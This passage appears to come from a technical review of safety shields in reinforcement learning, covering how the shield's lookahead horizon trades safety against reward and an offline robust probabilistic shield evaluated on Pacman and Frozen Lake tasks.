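The choice of horizon greatly affected safety in a test called "crossroads", where the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other offers more reward but can lead to an unsafe state. Shields that checked 75 steps ahead or fewer let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road and no episode was unsafe, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

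In another task, the agent must collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in. Extending the horizon from 6 steps to 200 reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also reduced the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24. A designer has to choose the horizon without knowing in advance how safe the agent will be or how much reward it will collect.

### Shields from recorded data

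Collecting new data is sometimes too dangerous or expensive. For such cases, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from records of an existing policy. Unusually, their shield uses the full reach-avoid formula, ¬F U G. They estimate a range for each transition probability and compute the best reach-avoid probability achievable under the worst values in those ranges. The shield allows an action if this probability is above 1 − θ after the action. The designer must know G, F and which transitions are possible.

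In Galesloot and colleagues' experiments, the ranges all contain the true values with probability at least 0.9. If they do, every action the shield allows leaves the agent able to achieve a success probability of at least 1 − θ, provided that some action in each state meets this requirement. Like other local rules, the shield does not guarantee that the agent will achieve that probability. Galesloot and colleagues deliberately ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable.

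They combined the shield with two methods that try to improve on the policy in the records, and repeated each experiment 1000 times. The shield helped most with small datasets. In a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the overall average of the unshielded runs, at every dataset size.

More data did not always make the shield safer, and for some tasks the recorded policy performed worse under the shield as the dataset grew. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen thresholds that worked well for small datasets and kept them fixed. More data narrows the ranges and makes the worst case look less bad, so more actions pass the same threshold.

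The experiments measure safety mainly by average reward. A negative average means that the agent sometimes enters F, but a positive average doesn't rule this out, since successful runs can offset accidents. In the Frozen Lake task, the agent must cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole. With small datasets, neither the shielded nor the unshielded policies reached the goal, but the shielded ones avoided the holes while the unshielded ones fell in.
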